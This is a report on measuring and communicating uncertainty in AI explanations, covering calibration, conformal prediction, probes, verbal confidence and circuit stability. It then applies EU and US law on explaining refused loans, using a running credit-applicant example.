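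Good overall calibration can also hide bad calibration for particular groups. If a model is right about 90 of 100 city applicants and 70 of 100 rural ones, a stated confidence of 80% matches its overall accuracy but is too low for city applicants and too high for rural ones. Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that developers promise hospitals calibrated probabilities, consistent performance across groups of patients, and higher uncertainty on unfamiliar cases. A hospital would check these promises after it starts using the system, and a significant rise in calibration error could count as a breach. Kelly acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital would have to set its own. Kelly supports the proposal with an argument and an illustrative case, but nobody has yet shown that such promises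 lead to better decisions.

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. With a cut-off of 0.75, it gets no outcomes for people who score 0.71, so it can't check whether 0.71 was accurate. To check, it would need records from a time when its cut-off was lower, or it would have to approve a few people at random whom it would normally refuse.

### Conformal prediction

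Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The lender starts with n past loans that it did not use to train the model. For each, it calculates one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a high number means a bad prediction. It chooses an acceptable error rate α, sorts the numbers, and takes the one in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ (rounded up) as a limit q. For a new applicant x, it keeps every outcome y that stays within the limit:

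$$C(x)=\{\,y:\ 1-p(y\mid x)\le q\,\},\qquad P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 loans and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest number. If q is 0.72, the set includes any outcome with a probability of at least 0.28. Somebody who scores 0.90 has a 0.10 chance of default, so her set contains only "repay". The applicant who scored 0.71 has a 0.29 chance of default, so her set contains both "repay" and "default", and the lender can't rule out either at this error rate.

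The guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one, provided that new applicants are statistically like past ones, which a recession could change. The guarantee is also an average over applicants, so it is less informative about any one of them. If the sets were right for 760 of 800 applicants in cities but only 50 of 100 in the countryside, they would still be right for 810 of the 900, or 90%.

An applicant who gets a single answer can't assume it has a 90% chance of being right, because the 90% also counts sets with both outcomes, which are always right. If 500 of 1,000 applicants get both outcomes and 900 sets are right overall, only 400 of the 500 single answers are right, or 80%. The lender can apply the 90% target to each group of applicants by running the procedure separately for each, if it has enough past loans in every group. But without further assumptions about the data, no method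 can guarantee 90% for every individual and keep the sets small enough to be useful.

### Features for unfamiliar names

If the lender uses a language model, its activations might be a better sign of a mistake than its output. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active almost exclusively on one group or the other. One feature is active on the film *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

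When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller Gemma model, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented details about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

These features appeared to control whether the model answers when researchers pushed the activations by about twice their normal overall size. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same features in Gemma at values that occur on ordinary text. They paired questions about known and unknown names, then patched the feature's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name one. The patch reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference in how often the model abstained,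 and abstention rose only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. The test did detect the effect of a different direction that controls refusals, so it wasn't simply too weak to find anything.

So these features are good evidence that a name is unfamiliar to the model, but poor evidence of how it decides whether to answer. A lender could still use such a feature as a warning, for example when an applicant's letter mentions an employer unfamiliar to the model. The decision could still be wrong if the employer were familiar.

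### Asking the same question several times

The simplest sign of uncertainty in a language model is the probability it assigns to its own answer. This works best for short answers, since a longer answer can have a low probability merely because there are many ways to word it.

Semantic entropy gets round this by grouping answers by meaning. A researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing. If p_c is the share of answers in group c, then

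$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose a clerk asks the model ten times what the applicant does for a living. If every answer is "a teacher", "she teaches" or "she works in teaching", all ten have the same meaning, so they form one group and the entropy is 0. If five answers mean teacher and five mean nurse, the entropy is 0.69. The method requires several runs for each question, so researchers have also trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from the activations in one run. Both approaches detect only inconsistency, so if the model makes the same mistake all ten times, the entropy is still 0.

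### Do probes beat output probabilities?

A probe can also predict errors directly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, using activations from before the model writes any of it. On tasks the probe had not seen, it had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on prompt length.

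Prompt length is a weak baseline, though. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe on the activations just before an answer scored 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from the model's calibrated output probabilities.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, training more than 2,000 probes and testing them on increasingly unfamiliar data. Their score measures how much discarding the least certain answers first improves the average quality of the rest. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. The table shows the results for a simple probe on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

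| Data used to train the probe | Short answers: probe | Short answers: output probability | Long answers: probe | Long answers: output probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| A range of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

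Output probability needs no training, so its score is the same down each column. On short answers, the probe does better than output probability on familiar data and worse on all other data. Only one probe-based method did better than output probability on new short-answer data, scoring 0.59 to its 0.57. On long answers, output probability is no better than chance. The probe is useful on familiar data, but neither method is much use on new data.

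Some of the decline depends on how the researchers graded the answers. When a language model graded the short answers, the probe kept 66% of its original score in the hardest setting, up from 51% with the standard measure. A new probe trained on the new data works, so the activations still contain information about errors there. But the relationship between the activations and correctness has changed, so the old probe relies on the wrong pattern.

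Internal signals can outperform output probabilities, but mostly on the kind of data used to train the probe. If a lender trained its probe on letters from salaried workers and then starts accepting applications from students, it should test the probe on students' letters before relying on it for those applications.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

Asking a language model how sure it is requires no access to its activations, but small models' answers are unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. On the same questions, probes get AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8.

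Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated how a model arrives at the confidence it states, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They found that the model assesses its confidence just after its answer, at the line break, and retrieves that assessment when asked, rather than working it out only then. When they replaced the activations at the line break with those from a question on which the model had been unsure, its stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The same replacement one token later had no such effect.

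The stored assessment also contains more information than the output probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But that doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. The model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.75 for the average probability of the words in its answer.

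In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about 3 billion parameters. They took questions that the models had got wrong with high confidence, replaced each wrong answer with the right one, and traced which components affected the confidence that followed. A small set of components in the middle and late layers raised confidence, largely regardless of whether the answer was correct. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' account of careful self-assessment. The two could both be right, since a model may assess its answer and also tend to express high confidence. The models also differ greatly in size, and Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which the models had been confidently wrong.

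Weakening ten of these components made the models' confidence much more realistic. On one set of factual questions, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.570 to 0.020. On a harder multiple-choice test, the best settings reduced the error by only 33% for one model and 57% for the other. A model could also have a low calibration error because it gives almost every answer the same low confidence, which wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that their method beats ordinary recalibration, which adjusts the stated confidence after the model has produced it.

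### A margin of error for LIME and SHAP

An explanation needs its own measure of uncertainty. LIME and Kernel SHAP both estimate their attributions from a sample of altered inputs, so a new sample gives slightly different numbers. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) introduced versions called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each attribution a range instead of a single value. They treat the model's output f(z) on an altered input as a weighted sum plus an error:

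$$f(z)=\phi\cdot z'+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

One method starts with a broad range of possible values for the attributions and narrows it as the software runs the model on more altered inputs, each weighted as in LIME or SHAP. *Select Wisely and Explain* (2021) notes that the software can also use the remaining uncertainty to choose which inputs to try next.

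Suppose one applicant's attribution for debt is −0.02, with a range from −0.06 to 0.02. The lender should not tell her that debt lowered her score, because debt may have raised it. Using four times as many altered inputs would roughly halve the width of the range and might show whether debt raised or lowered her score.

With enough inputs, the range shrinks to nothing, but the error term does not, because it also reflects how badly a weighted sum fits the model near this applicant. A lender that reports only the range could therefore give a poor approximation with a very small margin of error. The range also leaves out the choice of settings, such as which other applicants' postcodes SHAP fills in, so even an attribution of −0.175 with a tiny margin of error applies only to those settings.

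### How much do circuits vary?

Researchers usually report a circuit as a single diagram, without a margin of error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate. A researcher averages the effect of patching each connection over a set of prompts and keeps the connections with the largest effects, so a different set of prompts could give a different circuit.

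They measured this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again in each. They then compared the circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1,E_2)=\frac{|E_1\cap E_2|}{|E_1\cup E_2|}$$

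Suppose two circuits have 50 connections each and share 30. Together they contain 50 + 50 − 30 = 70 different connections, so their overlap is 30/70, or 0.43.

Across three small language models and three simple tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. At that level, two circuits with 50 connections each would share about 36. On average, the circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. Circuits were more stable with reworded prompts (0.799 overlap) and newly generated datasets (0.790). They varied more in the two Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2, which is a bad sign for explaining commercial assistants this way.

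The search settings mattered even more. On one task, changing two settings produced a circuit of 10 connections instead of 28, and the two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086). Yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so someone who saw only one of them would have no reason to doubt it.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Two circuits of 50 connections each would have to share at least 45 to exceed that threshold. They tested only one family of search methods, and their overlap measure counts every connection equally, so some circuits classed as unstable may have a core of connections that stays the same while the rest change. The threshold is still useful because it gives an auditor something definite to ask for.

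Passing a resampling test would not show that a circuit is correct, because a faulty method can return the same wrong circuit every time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong, and resampling is designed to detect only one of them.

| Problem | Example from the loan | Does resampling the prompts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A different sample of applications gives a different circuit | Yes |
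| Misspecification | Even the best small circuit predicts the model's refusals badly | No, but comparing the circuit's answers with the model's does |
| Non-identifiability | Several circuits fit equally well, however many applications the researcher uses | Sometimes, if the search switches between them |
| A mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe detects the postcode, and the lender says that the model used it | No |

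Uncertainty is harder still to estimate for the trace of a single refusal, because the researcher has only one application to sample from. She could reword the applicant's letter without changing its facts, repeat the trace with a dictionary trained from a different random start, and report which arrows appear each time. This would be a reasonable check, but the overlap would not be comparable with the 0.8, which applies to circuits found over many prompts.

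### How people read a stated confidence

A correct probability can still mislead people if they don't know what it is a probability of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it rains on about 30% of the days with this forecast. New York was the only city where most people chose that meaning. In the four European cities, many people thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area.

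Showing people a model's confidence affects how much they rely on the model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people guess, with a model's help, whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. People who could see the model's confidence followed it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Their final guesses did not become noticeably more accurate, perhaps because they knew little that the model didn't. Showing confidence might help more when people can get information the model lacks, such as when a loan officer can telephone an applicant's employer.

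Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. People judged the accuracy of the answers better when the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt where the model's own probabilities were low.

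Participants in both AI experiments judged model outputs that were not about themselves. An applicant reading her own refusal has far more at stake and may interpret the same number differently.

### What to tell the applicant

These results suggest that the lender should say what its probability refers to and give it as a count of actual people. It should also give the cut-off, since 0.71 alone doesn't explain a refusal. If it has little data on people like the applicant, it should tell her, because the count may not apply to her. It should also say which parts of its explanation it has tested and which it has inferred. Finally, a warning is of little use to an applicant unless someone will act on it, and Kelly wants uncertain cases to go to a human.

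A letter that met these conditions might read:

> You scored 0.71, and we lend to people who score at least 0.75. When our cut-off was lower, we lent to 2,000 people with scores close to yours, and 1,420 of them repaid. Only nine of the 2,000 lived in your district, so this figure may not be reliable for you. We ran our model again with a postcode across the river and changed nothing else. With that postcode, you would have scored 0.78, and we would have approved the loan. We do not know how the model uses postcodes. Because we have so little information about your district, a member of staff will review your application. Please tell us if any of the details below are wrong.

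The letter contains no percentage for the explanation. The sentence about the other postcode doesn't need one, because the lender checked it by running the model. A circuit overlap of 0.56 would mean nothing to most applicants, so the lender admits in the letter that it doesn't know how the model uses postcodes. An auditor should get the overlap, the number of resamples and the settings. The loan officer mainly needs to know that the lender has data on only nine people from this district, so that she treats the score as weak evidence when she reviews the case.

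## What must decision-makers explain by law?

How much of the letter above a lender must send by law depends on where the applicant lives and, in some places, on whether a person took part in the decision. The European Union regulates explanations through its data protection law and, more recently, its AI Act. The United States has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Legislators didn't write these rules with circuits or activations in mind, so applying them to a neural network takes some interpretation.

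### The GDPR and the automatic refusal

Suppose the refused applicant lives in the EU. Article 22 of the GDPR gives her the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects her. A lender may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on the contract or her consent must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

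If she asks, the lender must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision under Article 15(1)(h), and tell her its significance and likely consequences.

Her refusal arrived within seconds, so a computer almost certainly took the decision alone. It is less clear whether a decision is automated when a lender buys its scores from an agency and a clerk clicks "refuse". In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated the agency's score as a decision in itself. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the score counts as a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

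Article 22 therefore still covers the refusal if a clerk always follows the score, but probably not if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it. In the second case, the applicant's GDPR right to an explanation is doubtful. Article 15 doesn't rule it out, though, because it requires the information "at least" for automated decisions.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

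The leading case on what decision-makers must explain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

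The company's explanation was not much use to her. The company said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this account was false, since the operator had turned her down because of the real assessment. In this report's terms, the explanation looked both implausible and unfaithful.

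The Vienna court asked an expert what CK would need. He listed the personal data behind each factor, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. He added a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this information.

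The CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It reasoned that Article 15(1)(h) is meant to let people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. The ruling settles the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, at least for decisions under Article 22.

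The Court also held that a company can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of a network's weights would fail for the same reason. But a company can't refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

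The Court suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, or close to one. An explanation such as "With a postcode across the river, you would have scored 0.78" might therefore satisfy the GDPR without describing the network's layers. The Court left the final judgement to the court in Vienna, so its suggestion is a strong hint but doesn't guarantee that such an explanation will be enough for every lender.

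Lawyers summarise the ruling differently. According to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), companies must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes a duty to explain the procedure and principles rather than disclose the algorithm. The second reading fits the judgment better. The CJEU quoted official guidelines that do not require companies to disclose the full algorithm, and it did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. Under either reading, a company would breach its duty if it told an applicant nothing about how its formula treats her data.

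These rules could change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating them after the amendments to the AI Act had become law.

### When the lender pleads a trade secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and whose owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lender's scoring model may well qualify. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

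The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as CK's comparison list might have done.

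So the lender can't refuse the applicant's request just by claiming a trade secret, but it may be able to keep its model's weights from her. If it does, she depends on an official to find out whether her explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give false information if nobody checked. The CJEU's procedure lets an official check, but doesn't guarantee that the official can understand a large neural network.

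The opening words of Article 15 give the applicant a separate right to a copy of her own data, which she can check for simpler mistakes. She doesn't need an explanation of the model to discover that the £12,000 includes a car loan she has paid off.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, gives people another right to an explanation. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which Annex III lists by use, including credit assessment and recruitment. Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, applies when a deployer, such as a lender, bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than those for critical infrastructure). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful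 explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, covers decisions in which a person took a real part. It could apply if a loan officer read the applicant's score of 0.71, telephoned her employer and then refused the loan. Article 86 also covers more of how the decision was made. The cut-off of 0.75 is surely a main element of the decision, and so is whatever the employer said.

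Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right (Article 86(3)), so the applicant would normally rely on the GDPR for the automatic refusal. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, calls Article 86 the only right the AI Act gives affected people.

### Which duties the Omnibus postponed

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council postponed part of it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

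| Provisions | What they cover | Start date now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | The affected person's right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, as before |
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III uses such as credit assessment | Which systems are high-risk, and the duties of the companies that make and use them | 2 December 2027 |
| The same sections, for products under Annex I such as medical devices | The same | 2 August 2028 |

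Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends nor mentions it, so it began to apply on its original date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says more generally that obligations the amendments don't specifically address start on their original dates.

A lender that didn't want to explain itself could still argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators carefully moved other dates but left Article 86's date alone.

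The second argument rests on Article 111(2), which deals with older systems. As amended, it applies the regulation to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if they significantly change the design afterwards. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* takes the relevant date to be the new deadline. Read literally, this could exempt a lender already using its model from Article 86 until it redesigns the model, which it might never do. Here too, the applicant can fairly reply that the Omnibus's preamble presents the exemption as extra time for the companies that make such systems, and that explaining a decision to one person is not a design requirement.

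The date Article 86 takes effect did not change, but an applicant who relies on it today could expect a dispute about whether it applies to her lender yet. The GDPR is the safer basis for her claim.

The "transparency" duties that began in August 2026 come from Article 50, not Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes them as rules on informing users and marking AI-generated content, and they don't require anyone to explain a refused loan.

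### What lenders and their staff will need to know

The postponed duties mostly help the people who operate a system. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The loan officer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the lender to assign this oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it, and to tell applicants that it is using such a system.

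None of these articles specifies a method. A lender could meet Article 13 with a points card, a well-tested post hoc explanation or, in principle, an account of the model's circuits. A system would be harder to defend if its maker could say only that it is accurate on average, because the loan officer couldn't tell when to doubt it.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they must take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. An untrained loan officer may therefore receive an explanation that only a trained person can use.

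Another change could help an auditor who suspects that postcode is standing in for ethnicity. This is hard to test without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as specially protected data. A new Article 4a lets companies that use AI process such data in exceptional cases, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It doesn't require a lender that uses a model to check for bias.

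### Specific reasons in the United States

Now suppose the applicant lives in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to specific reasons for a refusal, whether a computer or a person made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can either send the reasons with the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and telling her only that she failed to reach a qualifying score, such as "you scored 0.71 and needed 0.75", is not enough.

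Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives an applicant must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the applicant's postcode, because it seems odd or embarrassing. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

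Accuracy still leaves the lender some choice. The commentary accepts several ways of finding the principal reasons, including two that compare an applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for people who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Suppose a points card produces these figures:

| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
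|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Income | 30 | 33 | 42 |

She lost 8 points on debt and 3 on income compared with people who just passed, so debt comes first. Compared with everyone, she lost 10 on debt and 12 on income, so income comes first. Both answers are acceptable, even though the model is a simple sum that anyone can read. SHAP values depend on the comparison group in much the same way.

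Neural networks make the duty harder to meet. In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the view that a lender can't excuse missing or vague reasons by saying its technology is too opaque to understand. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model. Lenders who use them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A circular only interprets the law, so the bureau can withdraw one without changing what the act and Regulation B require.

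Some states have passed explanation laws that cover more than credit. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required companies to give the principal reasons for harmful decisions in areas such as lending and employment, including how much AI contributed. It also let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before it took effect.

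### How faithful must the explanation be?

Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B requires a description of activations or circuits. But the phrases "actually applied" and "actually considered" rule out a reason that sounds good but played no part in the decision. The following table applies the two laws to explanations the lender might give. Its conclusions are interpretations of the rules, since no court has ruled on these explanations.

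| Explanation | GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| "Your debts are too high for your income" (when debt hardly mattered) | Not enough, because it is false | Not enough, because it is false |
| "You scored 0.71 and needed 0.75" | Probably not enough alone | Not enough |
| All the network's weights | Not enough, because she can't understand them | Not enough, because they don't state a reason |
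| "With a postcode across the river, you would have been approved" | May be enough | Probably enough if it clearly names her district as a principal reason |
| An accurate circuit diagram | Not enough unless somebody translates it into plain language | Not required, and not enough without specific reasons |

The law therefore requires an explanation to describe accurately how the decision depended on the person's data, but not how the model computed it. Using LIME or SHAP results would be riskier than giving a counterfactual, because they can mislead the person even when they are calculated correctly.

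A lawyer could read the law more strictly, arguing that a "procedure" is a series of steps and that a counterfactual reveals only their result. The CJEU's suggestion about varying the data makes this argument hard to defend as a general rule, but the internal steps may matter more when the complaint is about discrimination. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on specially protected data, such as ethnicity. If a network inferred the applicant's ethnicity from her postcode and refused her because of it, a mechanistic trace might reveal this when a counterfactual would not. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* doesn't address whether a decision can count as "based on" ethnicity because of a feature inside a network.

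An explanation that satisfies these laws may also do little to help someone get the decision reversed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that people need evidence that the decision is wrong, and that EU law already gives them a right to some of that evidence.

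## What evidence lets a person overturn a decision?

To get a refusal reversed, an applicant needs evidence that it was a mistake, and a faithful explanation may not provide that. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that it would have approved her with a postcode across the river. If she objects, the lender can reply that people in her district default more often, that its model has learned this, and that the refusal was therefore right.

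### Contestation and recourse

A person seeking recourse accepts the refusal, while a person contesting it argues that it was a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call recourse forward-looking because it aims at a future decision, and contestation backward-looking because it aims to change a past one.

One counterfactual will rarely serve both recourse and a challenge to the decision. The input variables that matter usually differ. Recourse needs things the applicant can change, like income, while complaints of discrimination mostly concern things she can't, like race or age. The lender also loses nothing by telling her to earn more, but it may lose money or trust if she finds a mistake. If the lender chooses which counterfactual to send, it can choose one that is useless for a challenge.

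Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. For them, a contestable decision requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, so an applicant may get a review and still lose it.

### What makes a refusal wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so a decision is normatively correct if it matches what the applicant would in fact do. Nobody can know that in advance. The lender therefore sets a cut-off and accepts that it will make some mistakes. A decision is epistemically correct if it is the one that the applicant's true probability of repayment warrants, given the input variables the lender uses. In symbols, the normatively correct, epistemically correct and actual decisions are

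$$d^{*}=y,\qquad d(x)=\mathbf{1}\{p(x)>\tau\},\qquad \hat d(\tilde x)=\mathbf{1}\{\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\}$$

Here 1 means approve and 0 means refuse. The variable y is 1 if she would repay. The true facts about her are x, p(x) is the share of people with those facts who repay, and τ is the cut-off of 0.75. The actual decision uses the model's estimate p̂ instead of the true share, and the recorded facts x̃ instead of the true ones.

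Suppose the model gives her 0.71 and the lender refuses. The refusal could be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

| True share of people like her who repay | Would she repay? | Epistemically | Normatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Yes | Correct | Incorrect |
| 0.72 | No | Correct | Correct |
| 0.78 | Yes | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 0.78 | No | Incorrect | Correct |

"Correct" here means only that the decision fits the lender's own standards. The applicant may think that a cut-off of 0.75 is too strict, or that nobody should judge her by her neighbours. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on such ethical grounds but leave these out of their analysis. The narrow standard helps in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender can hardly reject its own aims in a negotiation.

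No one can see the true share or what she would have done, so she has to rely on indirect evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues rank that evidence by how much it can establish.

| Level | What it means for the loan | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The true facts about her warranted approval | Wrong input values; predictive multiplicity |
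| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for somebody with similar facts | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a correct intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model gives somebody with similar facts the wrong score | LIME, combined with a correct intuition |

Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so evidence at the bottom two levels says little about whether this particular refusal should stand.

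### Why a counterfactual shows only an error nearby

People judge explanations against rules of thumb, for example that very similar applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues found a case that breaks this rule in a set of German credit records. A decision tree refused someone who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. This looks absurd, and the tree was indeed poor. The researchers had let it overfit its training data, and it got about 68% of test cases right, while approving everyone would have got about 70% right.

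Even so, the counterfactual doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. Let x be the applicant and x_c a counterfactual close to her. If the two should get the same decision but the model treats them differently, then

$$\hat d(x)\neq d(x)\quad\text{or}\quad \hat d(x_c)\neq d(x_c)$$

The correct decision is the same for the applicant and x_c, so at least one of the model's two different decisions is wrong. But the mistake may be the approval of x_c, in which case correcting it would leave the applicant's refusal in place.

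Their counterexample is a toy lender with a cut-off of 0.5. It knows one number about each person, between 0 and 1, and that number happens to equal the person's true chance of repaying. The model's score is twice the number up to 0.5, and 2 minus twice the number above that. Consider somebody at 0.20 and a counterfactual at 0.26. (Freiesleben and colleagues use 0.25, which falls exactly on the model's cut-off.)

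| | The person | The counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of repaying | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model's score | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve |

The model is badly wrong, and the intuition that these two people should get the same decision is right. Yet the refusal is correct.

LIME can establish even less. For somebody at 0.60, it accurately shows that a higher number lowers the model's score, when it should raise the score. The score of 0.80 is wrong, but the model still correctly approves everybody close to 0.60.

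The argument about Anchors, which concerns rules such as "anyone with savings like hers should get the loan", is less convincing. If such a rule is correct and covers the applicant, her own refusal is wrong, not just some decision near it. The counterexample for Anchors works only because its rule covers people below 0.50 and the person in question is at 0.55. Anchors is still no more useful, because somebody who already knows that she should get the loan can see that the refusal is wrong without any explanation of the model.

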